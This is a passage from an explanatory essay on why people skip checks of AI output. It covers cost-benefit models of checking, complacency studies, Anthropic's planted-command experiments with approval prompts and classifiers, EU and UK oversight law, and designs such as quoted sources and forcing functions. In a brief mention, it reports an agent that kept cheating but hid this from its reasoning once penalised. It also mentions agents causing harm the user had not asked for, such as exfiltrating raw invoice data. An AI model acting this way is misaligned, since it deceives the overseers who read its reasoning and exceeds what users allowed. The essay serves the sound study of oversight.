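In a second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had responded to a wrong diagnosis and asked what the student had seen. Eleven had accepted the diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had looked at. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal, when it was much lower.

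These numbers are small, and the students were unlike ordinary chatbot users. They had trained for hours, and the researchers had warned them that the aid could be wrong and told them to check it, so their use rate was far higher than anyone has found for citations. Even so, most of the students who made the error in the first experiment would have appeared in a click log as having done a complete check.

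### When a check is worth its cost

The other explanation is that people with limited time choose which checks to make. For a user who counts only time, a check is worth making when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that the output is wrong, *d* is the probability that the check exposes the error if there is one, *L* is the loss that catching the error would prevent, and *c* is the cost of the check.

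Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 percent of outputs are wrong, a check exposes 60 percent of errors, and each missed error wastes 50 minutes of the user's time. A check then saves 0.02 × 0.6 × 50 = 0.6 minutes, or 36 seconds, on average. If the check takes 90 seconds, the user loses time by checking and has a good reason not to.

But a wrong figure in a report may also waste the time of colleagues and customers. If the total loss is 500 minutes, a check saves six minutes on average, which is well worth the 90 seconds it takes, but the user who spends those 90 seconds still saves only 36 seconds of their own time on average.

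With these numbers, a check saves the user time on average only if more than 5 percent of outputs are wrong, but it saves time for everyone combined if more than 0.5 percent are. When the error rate is between those two figures, users who consider only their own time will skip checks that others would want them to make. Many users do care about their colleagues, and an employer can penalize careless work, but a stranger who reads the report has no such influence.

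If some checks aren't worth making, skipping one is not enough to show complacency. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that researchers first have to work out how often an ideal operator would look at an instrument. Someone who looks less often than that is complacent. Missing a failure doesn't prove complacency either, because even an ideal operator has other instruments to watch and will miss some failures.

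*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this idea to a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. Its model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention. By this measure, people in an earlier experiment who had constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others. However, they became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with growing complacency.

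In that model, how often an overseer should look doesn't depend on how reliable the automation is, whereas in the formula above, a lower error rate makes each check worth less. Whether an overseer is judged complacent therefore depends partly on how the researcher assigns the costs.

Experiments suggest that people respond to effort and rewards much as the formula implies. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies with 731 participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. In most of the studies, an AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. The researchers measured how often people accepted its wrong suggestions.

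When people saw only a suggested exit for a maze, they accepted more wrong suggestions in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Checking a suggestion meant solving the maze, which took more work in larger mazes. Some participants also saw a highlighted path to the suggested exit. This reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions in the largest mazes, where following a line is much easier than finding the way out, but made no clear difference in the others. Written directions ("left, up, right") took more effort to follow than the line, and people who had them did no better than people with no explanation. In another study, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

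Checking was unusually rewarding in the mazes because every wrong path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it would find the mistake. Errors are seldom so plain in the reasoning that accompanies a chatbot's answer, as the experiment with engineering entrance exams showed. The maze result still suggests that many explanations fail to improve oversight because reading them can take about as much effort as solving the problem.

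### Testing the two explanations

In Anthropic's test with planted commands, testers refused a smaller share of dangerous commands after many prompts than early in a session. This suggests that their attention declined, since the later commands were no harder to read and would have done no less damage. But a tester who had seen 50 harmless prompts might also have saved effort by reasoning that the next one was probably harmless too.

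Claude Code users send back plans far more often than they refuse single commands. This fits better with the explanation that overseers use their limited time where it helps most. A plan covers many actions, so a minute reading one can prevent more trouble than a minute reading a single command.

Some results fit both explanations. In one of the maze studies, the suggested path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong suggestions. The colour meant the error took less effort to find, but it also drew attention to the error. The effect of a bonus also fits both explanations, because a bonus makes checking worthwhile and may also keep people alert. Motivation also reduces the low-prevalence effect, according to the title of the 2025 paper on intrinsic motivation.

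The two explanations may mostly apply to different steps of a check. In the life-support experiment, the students seem to have saved effort when choosing what to open. They completed 97.6 percent of the necessary steps for the simplest faults but 91.1 percent for the most laborious ones, and over time they opened fewer readings that were useful but not essential. Saving effort is a weaker explanation for overlooking a number already on the screen, since the student had only to read it. If so, easier checks and higher stakes would raise the use rate, but people could still miss information they had opened.

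To economise on checks, people also need a fair idea of how often the system is wrong, and those who rarely check have little chance to find out. Suppose 1,000 outputs contain 20 errors, and a user checks 100 outputs at random and catches 60 percent of the errors in them. The user will find about one error and may conclude that the system is almost perfect. Appearances can also mislead people, which may be one reason users checked facts less often when Claude produced a finished artefact.

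Seeing a failure can correct the belief that a system is nearly perfect. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues had the aid give half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start. When it failed again at the end, 2 of these 44 students accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 for whom this was the first failure. Among students in the longer sessions, those who had seen the early failure completed 97.4 percent of the necessary checks, and the others completed 92.0 percent. Trust in the aid slowly recovered, but the extra checking continued.

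By contrast, a longer run of correct diagnoses did not clearly make students more careless. Among those who had seen no early failure, 6 of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and 3 of 22 did so after twenty. But the longer sessions lasted only about two hours, far less than months of using the same tool at work.

### Expertise, time and responsibility

The probability that a check exposes an error, *d*, depends heavily on who is checking, though the formula treats it as fixed. In September 2026, Anthropic published *How people check Claude's work*, for which an AI interviewed 129 people about their recent work. All had registered for Anthropic's courses on using AI. Of these, 51 percent described checking Claude's output against something outside the conversation, such as source documents, tests or another person.

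Sixty-two participants named something that made checking difficult. The most common obstacle was a lack of expertise in the subject, although Anthropic had expected time pressure. Some people without technical training couldn't tell good code from bad. One person watched gardening videos to learn enough to judge Claude's recommendations.

The participants were volunteers describing their own habits, and most used AI daily. Because they had time for a course and an unpaid interview, they may also have been under less time pressure than most people. Anthropic does not claim that the results apply to AI users in general. But even these keen, experienced users named a lack of expertise as the main obstacle.

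If the user in the earlier example knew little about the subject and would recognise only one error in ten, the average value of a check would fall from 36 seconds to six. Even with a total loss of 500 minutes, a check would save only one minute on average, less than the 90 seconds it takes. Urging this user to check would waste time, and it would be better to give the work to someone who can recognise the errors.

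Eighteen interviewees described missing one of Claude's errors, and half of them said the experience changed how they work. Some now have Claude quote its source text before it recommends anything. This is consistent with the lasting effect that an early failure had on the engineering students, although people tend to remember dramatic failures better than dull ones.

Time pressure probably matters more to people who can't set their own pace. For someone with a target to meet, a 90-second check also delays the next case, so they give up more by doing it. Cigna's doctors received monthly scorecards of the cases they had cleared, which gave them a reason to hurry that a person asking about gardening doesn't have.

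Disagreeing with the system can take time too, which reduces the benefit of finding an error. If contesting a wrong recommendation takes 15 of the 50 minutes that catching it would save, the average value of a check to the user falls from 36 seconds to about 25.

When several people could make the same check, each may leave it to the others. The 2010 review found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, so adding a second reviewer may not solve the problem. Suppose one reviewer with sole responsibility would catch 60 percent of errors, but two reviewers who rely on each other would each catch 30 percent. If their misses are independent, together they would catch 51 percent (1 − 0.7 × 0.7), fewer than the single reviewer. The researchers Xu and colleagues surveyed about references may have left checks to others in this way. Nearly all held authors responsible for accurate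 citations, and most of those who answered as reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly.

### When systems become more reliable

Checking a system becomes less worthwhile as it makes fewer errors, and people may stop before errors are rare enough to ignore. The table continues the earlier example, in which checking is worthwhile for the user only when more than 5 percent of outputs are wrong. The user is assumed to check every output when the error rate is above that level and none when it is below.

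| Per 1,000 outputs | 6% wrong | 4% wrong | 2% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Errors the user catches | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Errors that get through | 24 | 40 | 20 |
| Minutes spent checking | 1,500 | 0 | 0 |
| Minutes lost by everyone to errors | 12,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |

When the system's error rate falls from 6 to 4 percent, the losses from errors rise by two thirds. Other people bear the increase, while the user is better off. Checking and the user's own share of the losses (50 minutes for each error that gets through) together take 2,700 minutes at 6 percent and 2,000 minutes at 4 percent.

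If people go from checking everything to checking nothing, fewer errors get through only if the error rate falls by a larger proportion than the share of errors that checking used to catch. Checking caught 60 percent of errors here, so the error rate has to fall from 6 percent to below 2.4 percent. A further improvement to 2 percent is enough.

Real users would stop checking at different points because they differ in how much an error would harm them and how often they think the system is wrong. Checking would therefore decline gradually, and losses might not rise at all. People also tend to give more important work to a reliable system, which raises the loss from each error. Someone who keeps track of the stakes would then check more again, but someone who has lost the habit might not.

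People who continue to check may also catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. At those detection rates, an item that appears in 1 percent of bags would be missed about 0.8 times per 1,000 bags, and an item that appears in 0.15 percent would be missed about 1.1 times. An item could therefore become nearly seven times rarer and still get through at least as often. The comparison is rough because the rare and common items were different objects, and some of the rare ones may have been harder to see.

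## Whether unused checks defeat the case for human oversight

Companies and governments often defend an AI system on the ground that a person can check it. Google did so in the Munich case, when it argued that readers could verify AI Overviews through the links. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, questions a similar assumption in US policy on AI in government, that accountability remains intact as long as a person reviews the output. Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

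1. Evidence of the system's serious errors is visible through the affordance.
2. The overseer will use the affordance.
3. Using it will reveal the errors to the overseer.
4. The overseer can act on them in time.
5. Therefore, human oversight keeps the risk acceptable.

Nobody expects an overseer to catch everything, so each premise only has to hold often enough. Let *e* be the expected harm from the system's errors without oversight, *T* the most harm that is acceptable, and *D* the share of the harm that overseers prevent. The conclusion is true if

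*e* × (1 − *D*) ≤ *T*

The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands planted among their approval prompts. If every such command does equal harm, *D* is 0.136, and oversight can make an unacceptable risk acceptable only if the harm without it is at most about 16 percent above the acceptable level. If the harm would be acceptable without oversight, the system is safe because it seldom makes serious errors, not because someone oversees it.

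### What disuse does to the argument

One premise of the case for human oversight is that overseers will use the affordances they have. Disuse is evidence against this premise, and showing that an affordance exists doesn't support it. Most of the AI Overviews in Pew's study cited at least three sources, but readers clicked on a cited source in about 1 percent of visits. The links would have been just as available if readers had clicked on them in 90 percent of visits, so their presence is no evidence for either rate.

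Instructions and training are only slightly better evidence. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, looked at how employers use software that scores job applicants. Its *Meaningful human involvement* includes a case study of a hiring manager who was trained to review every score but concentrated on candidates marked green and only glanced at those marked red before rejecting them. Anyone who cited the training records as evidence of oversight would have been wrong about the red candidates.

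But a low use rate doesn't by itself refute the case for human oversight, because an overseer may check few outputs and still check most of the ones with errors. The evidence that overseers are this selective is mixed. Users of the research assistant Asta followed links less often on its weaker reports, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. However, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong.

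### Whether rare audits deter

A train company can get most passengers to pay without inspecting every ticket. Similarly, an occasional audit could make an AI company careful with all its outputs, including the ones nobody checks. If so, a low rate of use doesn't weaken the case for human oversight, because the checks work by threatening a penalty rather than by catching each error.

Suppose a company gains *G* from a careless practice, an audit has a probability *q* of examining it and a probability *d* of recognising it, and the company then loses *F*. A company that cares only about money will avoid the practice if

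*q* × *d* × *F* > *G*

If a company saves $50,000 by not testing an update, and an audit has a 2 percent chance of exposing this, the penalty has to exceed $2.5 million to deter it. A much smaller penalty is enough when the update spoils many decisions. If it spoils 300, and auditors examine 1 percent of decisions at random and recognise every spoiled one, they have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The penalty then only has to be about $53,000.

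Audits can therefore deter a company from a careless practice that affects many cases, provided that the auditor can impose a real loss. A reader who finds a false citation in a chatbot's answer usually can't, because complaining or switching to another product does the company very little harm. Readers who open 1 percent of sources are a weaker deterrent than ticket inspectors who check 1 percent of passengers, because the inspectors can issue fines.

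Deterrence also depends on the audited party responding to the threat. Companies can respond, and so can human reviewers who know that their employer plants errors in some of their files. An AI model does not pay its developer's fines. Developers can penalise a model during training, but this may not have the effect they want. When OpenAI's researchers penalised an agent whose reasoning mentioned cheating, it still cheated to some extent but stopped mentioning it, so the penalty reduced *d* in the formula.

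Audits also do nothing for people whose files aren't audited. If a benefits office reviews one refusal in 100, the threat of review may improve the system over the year, but nobody examines the other 99. Leaving decisions unexamined may be acceptable for film recommendations, but data-protection law, as described below, treats it as a serious defect in decisions about people's jobs or benefits.

### Records and who gets the blame

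Another reply is that oversight features are useful even if nobody looks at them before something goes wrong. A log can show what caused the harm, who should compensate the victim and what to repair. OpenAI's records of the Medicare intrusion let the company describe, months later, what its agent had done. A designated overseer also gives people affected by a decision someone to complain to.

This is a good reason to keep records, but it shows only that someone may be able to answer for the harm, not that the harm is unlikely. An investigation can prevent later harm if it leads to a repair. That may be enough for an error that an organisation can reverse, such as a wrongly refused payment, but it is little help with a deleted archive or a leaked password.

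Records can also lead people to blame the wrong party. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) analysed several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage of them. The title compares the human operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", as EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, puts it in describing a session by Elish. This can happen accidentally or intentionally.

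Approval prompts could easily have this effect. A coding agent's log might record that a programmer approved a destructive command at 2:02 p.m. It is less likely to record that the prompt showed only one opaque line, or that the programmer had approved 80 harmless requests that day. An investigator who relied on the log would see the approval but have poor evidence about the design that encouraged it.

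Sometimes the operator deserves the blame. A doctor who has the patient's file, enough time and the authority to refuse, and who signs without looking, has neglected a duty. One way to tell such cases from crumple zones is to ask how other people would have done in the same position. In Anthropic's experiment, 86 percent of testers approved the dangerous command. If a working programmer made the same mistake under similar conditions, blaming them would explain very little, and replacing them would probably not prevent the next mistake.

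### Whether a few checkers protect everyone

A small number of careful readers may be enough if many people rely on the same text. If each of *n* readers independently has a probability *u* of checking an answer, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − *u*)ⁿ

If 1 percent of readers check an answer and 500 people read it, the chance that at least one of them checks is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or over 99 percent. On average, 99 people will read the answer before anyone checks it, but later readers could benefit. Mistakes in popular encyclopedia articles and widely used software can get corrected in this way, even though hardly any users look for them.

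If a chatbot writes an answer for one person, the chance that someone checks it is 1 percent. Many AI outputs have only one reader, and if that reader doesn't check them, no one else will. Examples include a summary of a patient's notes, a script for one company's invoices or a command for an agent to run on someone's laptop.

Even when many readers see the same answer, a check protects the others only if the checker recognises the error and reports it, and someone then corrects the answer. Suppose that 1 percent of readers check the answer, 60 percent of those checkers recognise the error, and a tenth of those who recognise it report it. Each reader then has a 0.06 percent chance of producing a report. The chance of at least one report from 500 readers is 26 percent, compared with over 99 percent if every check led to a report.

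The calculation also assumes that checkers are spread evenly over subjects. A few habitual sceptics could do all the checking without changing the result much, as long as some of them read every popular answer. But suppose that readers of half the answers check 2 percent of the time, and readers of the other half never check. The average use rate is still 1 percent. With 500 readers per answer, nearly every answer in the first half gets checked and none in the second half does, so the overall chance that an answer gets checked is about 50 percent.

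The reply is stronger because people who use different answers may still share a model. Researchers compared hundreds of thousands of citations with their sources and found faults that no single user could have measured. If a developer responds by improving the model, all its users benefit, including those who never open a link. This works for faults that recur across many answers, but it can't correct a particular false figure in a report someone is about to send to a client.

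### Whether human review adds a layer

Defenders of oversight may concede that people miss most errors but still want human review as an additional layer. Safety engineers often combine imperfect barriers so that one might stop what another lets through. If an automatic classifier misses 11 percent of dangerous commands and a person catches 13.6 percent of those, the person's review could be worthwhile where a single command can destroy a database.

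That calculation assumes that the person is as good at catching the commands the classifier misses as at catching the rest. Anthropic published enough figures to test the assumption. People refused only six of the commands that the classifier allowed, and the other numbers follow from the totals:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
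| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked, or 14.6 percent, but only 6 of the 116 that it missed, or 5.2 percent. If testers and the classifier had failed independently, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. The difference is too large to be explained by chance, assuming that each planted command counts as a separate test. If many testers saw the same few commands, the result might depend on one or two of those commands.

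The likely reason is that some commands look harmless to both people and classifiers. A layer of review is most valuable when it catches what the other layers miss, but here the person failed most often on the commands the classifier missed. Adding a person to the classifier would have reduced the missed commands from 116 to 110. By the earlier formula, the classifier alone makes the risk acceptable if the harm without any review is up to 9.1 times the acceptable level. Adding a person raises that limit to 9.6 times.

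Even this small gain may be an overestimate, because in the experiment the testers and the classifier judged the commands separately. People who know that a classifier has already approved a command may check it less carefully, though they may check more carefully if the classifier handles the routine commands and leaves them only a few.

A person may be more useful when the classifier fails completely, as in an outage. The person would then still stop some of the 137 commands that both the person and the classifier caught. Auto mode already gives people a role when the classifier runs into difficulty. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user then has more reason to read the prompts than in an ordinary session, because something has repeatedly looked dangerous. The experiment didn't test whether people do read them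 more carefully.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must supply a system so that overseers "are enabled" to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Read literally, this requires only that overseers be able to do these things. If an overseer could do all five but never did any, that would not show that the provider had broken the rule.

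The word "effectively" allows a stricter reading. If a provider's own tests showed that trained overseers approved most dangerous outputs, it would be hard to argue that people can oversee the system effectively. The article also requires measures that suit the system's risks and context of use, and a long queue of cases is part of that context. The duties do not apply yet, so courts have not had to choose between these readings.

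The delay that the European Commission proposed in 2025 became law in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets these dates:

| Systems | Date |
|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI covered by EU product-safety law | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

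Other high-risk systems already in use before the first two dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The same regulation also softened a related duty, so providers and deployers no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough and only have to take measures that support such understanding.

One paragraph of Article 14 does require someone to perform a check. When a system identifies a person remotely, for example by matching a face in a crowd, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate verification matters because two reviewers who rely on each other may catch fewer errors than one working alone. But EU or national law can waive the requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest.

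### What "meaningful" involvement requires

Data-protection law comes closer to requiring that checks be performed. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Regulators have long rejected the idea that an organisation can avoid this rule by having an employee click "confirm" on each decision. According to a 2019 article by Data Protection Report, the ICO's view was that if reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and can't demonstrate that they assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated. Both conditions matter, because reviewers of a very good system will also routinely agree with it.

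The UK has since written the test into its own version of the GDPR. Since February 2026, UK law has treated a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The ICO's draft guidance from March, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), includes criteria for both the reviewer's capacity and the reviewer's performance. The reviewer should have suitable training, be able to influence the outcome and have the authority to change it, and should also assess the decision and take the relevant information into account.

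The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision before it takes effect. Occasional spot checks do not satisfy the guidance, even if they are an effective deterrent, because the decisions that nobody checks have no meaningful human involvement.

Leaving a check unused can therefore change the legal status of individual decisions. In the ICO's hiring example, the rejection of the red candidates was solely automated, even though a manager had clicked the button. In the same recruitment round, the decision on a candidate whose answers the manager had read and weighed could have had meaningful human involvement. Most employers the ICO spoke to believed they were using the software only to support decisions, but the evidence suggested that in practice they were making solely automated ones.

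This does not necessarily make the rejections illegal. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that the UK's new rules replaced a general ban, which had exceptions, with a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. An employer can either ensure that someone properly considers each candidate or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards, which include telling candidates about the decision and letting them contest it. Admitting that a system is automated may protect candidates better than having a reviewer who doesn't properly consider their cases, but only if candidates know about their rights and use them, which they may not.

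The EU may keep its stricter article, Article 22, unchanged. The European Commission proposed changing it as part of a wider revision of digital law. But a draft from the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed this.

Even the UK test doesn't require reviewers to catch errors. A conscientious reviewer who reads every file but misses most of the mistakes still provides meaningful involvement in the legal sense. The students in the life-support experiment who opened all the right readings and still accepted a wrong diagnosis might also pass. The rule protects a person's interest in having someone consider their case, which is valuable in itself, but complying with it isn't evidence that reviewers catch most errors.

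### Green's critique and the case for oversight duties

The best-known criticism of such rules is *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, which examined 41 policies and found two flaws. First, the policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, which most of the evidence contradicts. Second, they therefore create a false sense of security, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms and for blame to fall on front-line staff when something goes wrong. Green cites a case in Detroit as an example of this blame shifting.

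Green would require an agency to prove that human oversight works before relying on it. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reproduces comments to the Financial Times in which Green also pointed to a practical obstacle, that overseers have many cases to review and little time.

The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too general. Green acknowledges contrary evidence from Allegheny County, where staff overrode many of the erroneous scores. But the term "human oversight" covers both their work and the batch denials at Cigna, so a policy that requires it without specifying the conditions could produce either.

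Defenders of oversight duties can reply that the law forces organisations to create good conditions for oversight. The AI Act requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Without such a duty, an employer who wanted to save money would have less reason to provide any of this. The ICO also says that meaningful human involvement can be a safeguard in its own right, if it covers every candidate and not only those with high scores.

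Some defenders of oversight value it for reasons other than catching errors. A person who loses a benefit may be owed an explanation from someone with the power to reconsider, even if that official is no more accurate than the software. Disuse damages this view too, because an official who never opened the file can't explain the decision or claim to have considered the person's circumstances.

Green and the defenders of human oversight disagree less than they seem to. Both can accept a duty of oversight that comes with a requirement to prove that it works. The evidence on citations, approval prompts and batch denials supports Green on the burden of proof, since people check far less than designers and lawmakers tend to assume. But it doesn't support abolishing the duty, because removing an ineffective reviewer doesn't fix the system's errors.

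### Safety arguments that cite a human or a readable trace

AI companies also cite oversight as a reason to consider their products safe. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code's approval prompts keep users safe, but added that users eventually stop paying close attention to them. Its announcement of auto mode called asking about every file change and command "a safe default". These statements are reasonable if they compare approval prompts with no safeguard at all, since a few refusals are better than none. But if they mean that the risk is acceptable, they rely on a prompt being available, and the company's later experiment showed that this guarantees little.

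The weak point of arguments that cite readable reasoning depends on who reads it. An automated monitor can read every trace, so disuse is not the problem, but evidence of misconduct may not appear in the text, because models can leave out what influenced them or do more of their work outside it. Human readers may also miss an error even when they read the reasoning, as the experiment with engineering entrance exams showed.

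Different evidence would therefore repair different arguments:

| Premise | Weak evidence | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are visible | The product has a log or a reasoning display | Known errors leave recognisable signs in what the overseer sees |
| The overseer looks | Policies, training records, completed approvals | Overseers open the evidence in cases that turn out to be wrong |
| Looking reveals the error | Overseers say they feel confident | Overseers find planted errors during ordinary work |
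| The overseer acts in time | There is a stop button | Drills show that people stop harmful actions before the damage is done |

Official guidance already covers some of this. The ICO's *Human review* tells organisations to set target accuracy rates, give reviewers a manageable caseload, and log overrides with the reasons for them. It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which organisations deliberately give reviewers misleading information to test whether their input is meaningful. This is close to a seeded error test, but the guidance lists it only as an option.

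A seeded test can be small and still informative. If overseers catch all of 29 planted errors, an organisation can be 95 percent confident that they catch at least 90 percent of errors of that kind. If they miss one, the test needs 46 errors to support the same conclusion. Showing a detection rate of at least 99 percent takes 299 errors with no misses. These figures assume that the planted errors resemble real ones and that overseers work under normal conditions. Anthropic's testers refused a smaller share of dangerous commands after many prompts, so a test during the first ten minutes of a shift would not support a claim about the eighth hour.

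If the safety argument relies on several layers, the organisation should test them on the same errors and report how many get past all of them. For Anthropic's classifier and testers, multiplying the separate miss rates would have given 9.5 percent instead of the actual 10.4 percent. The difference was small because the testers caught so little. If two good layers missed many of the same errors, multiplication could understate the risk many times over.

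Data on harm in real use would test the conclusion more directly. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. The comparison is suggestive, but people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work, a model graded the harm, and the rates cover only flagged sessions. Randomly assigning users to a mode would remove the first problem.

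Anthropic's work with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, shows one way to test improvements. Apollo gave Anthropic examples of attacks that had got past its classifier, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against them. Apollo then tested the new version on other attacks that Anthropic had not seen. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old version had caught. An organisation could assess training for human reviewers in the same way, using one set of planted errors for practice and another for the test. It could sensibly start with reviews of high-stakes changes to live systems, because Anthropic still leaves these to people and its August post gives no detection rate for them.

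## Designs that make checking the default

A default check takes place unless someone acts to prevent it. A spelling checker that underlines mistakes as the writer types is an everyday example, whereas a source link does nothing until a reader clicks on it. Designers can bring AI oversight closer to the spelling checker by changing different steps between an available check and a corrected error:

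| Design | What it changes | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Source passage beside the claim | Opening the source and finding the evidence | Compare the passage with the claim |
| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Recognising the error | Form a judgment and keep it if the AI is wrong |
| Prompts that state consequences | Finding the evidence | Judge whether the consequence is acceptable |
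| Planted errors | Attention during the search | Search as usual |
| Review by a second AI model | Every step up to recognising the error | Settle the cases that the model passes on |
| Sandbox | The harm an error can do | Decide what the AI may reach |

### The source passage beside the claim

Someone who opens a cited page usually has to search it for the relevant sentence. An interface can print that sentence next to the claim, so the reader only has to compare two short texts. In the earlier example, a check saved the user 36 seconds on average but took 90. If displaying the passage cut the checking time to 20 seconds, the error rate above which checking is worth the user's time would fall from 5 percent to about 1.1 percent.

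People look at evidence that is easy to open. Most participants in the earlier fact-checking experiment did, though ordinary readers would probably open less of it. The interactive maths solutions also suggest that people catch more errors when a display makes the comparison easier.

The citation audits often found working links to pages that were on the right subject but didn't support the claim. Requiring a displayed quotation for every citation would expose this fault, because the AI would have no supporting passage to show.

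A quoted passage doesn't show whether the page it comes from is reliable, and it can mislead out of context. A page might describe a drug as safe for healthy adults and warn pregnant women against it two paragraphs later. Software can confirm that the quoted words appear on the page, but the AI system that wrote the claim usually also picks the quotation. Readers may also come to treat any quotation as proof, just as they trusted answers more when the answers had citations, which they didn't open.

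### Deciding before the answer appears

Cognitive forcing functions are interruptions that make people think at the moment of decision instead of following their first impression. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested whether similar interruptions help people notice an AI's mistakes.

In one experiment, 199 people saw pictures of meals and had to remove the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave advice, which was wrong on a quarter of the questions because it had overlooked the right ingredient. Two ordinary designs showed the advice and an explanation immediately. Of the three forcing designs, one made people answer before they saw the advice and then let them revise, one made them wait 30 seconds for it, and one showed it only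 if they pressed a button.

| Choice of ingredient to remove | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but people without any AI still did much better on the same questions. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 41 points in the ordinary designs, and the forcing designs recovered 19 of those points.

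Overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was right on three quarters of the questions, and the averages imply that on those questions people were correct about 67 percent of the time with forcing designs and 72 percent with ordinary ones. This difference may be due to chance. If it is real, forcing makes most sense where following wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice.

Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it. People who trusted and liked a system more did worse when it was wrong. But average ratings did not differ significantly between forcing designs and ordinary ones, either for liking (3.62 and 3.78 out of 5) or for trust (3.72 and 3.91). Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Lower trust is also a reasonable response to noticing the AI's mistakes.

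The cost in time is easier to calculate. A 30-second wait on each of 200 cases adds 100 minutes to a working day.

Forcing may also help some people more than others. When a correct answer required choosing both what to remove and the best replacement, forcing raised correct answers on questions the AI got wrong from 2 to 11 percent among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among the others, the rise from 3 to 6 percent could be chance. But both groups improved by a similar amount when only the choice of what to remove counted.

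Participants answered only 12 scored questions with each design, too few to show how they would adapt. An official who has to enter a first answer on every case might soon type anything to reveal the AI's recommendation. A supervisor could detect this by comparing first answers with the correct ones, because careless entries would be little better than guesses.

Another way to interrupt automatic agreement is to require a reason for accepting a recommendation as well as for rejecting it. The Home Office's immigration tool asks for a reason only when a caseworker rejects one. Asking for a reason in both cases would change the earlier condition under which a reviewer who wants to save time rejects a recommendation:

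*p* > (*c*ᵣ − *c*ₐ) / *L*

Here *p* is the estimated chance of error, *L* is the minutes lost to a mistake, and *c*ᵣ and *c*ₐ are the extra minutes that rejecting and accepting take. In the earlier example with a 40 percent threshold, making accepting take three extra minutes would lower the threshold to 10 percent.

If reviewers spend three minutes writing a reason for each acceptance, 1,000 acceptances take 50 hours, and reviewers may start pasting in a stock phrase. Answers to questions about the file, such as which document shows that a tenancy has ended, are harder to fake. An office could ask such questions after a random tenth of decisions, which would take about five hours and show whether the reviewer had opened the file.

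### Prompts that show consequences

Someone who reads an approval prompt carefully can still miss a danger. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is permitted and the file name looks harmless, so sending the file is forbidden only because of what the agent put in it several steps earlier.

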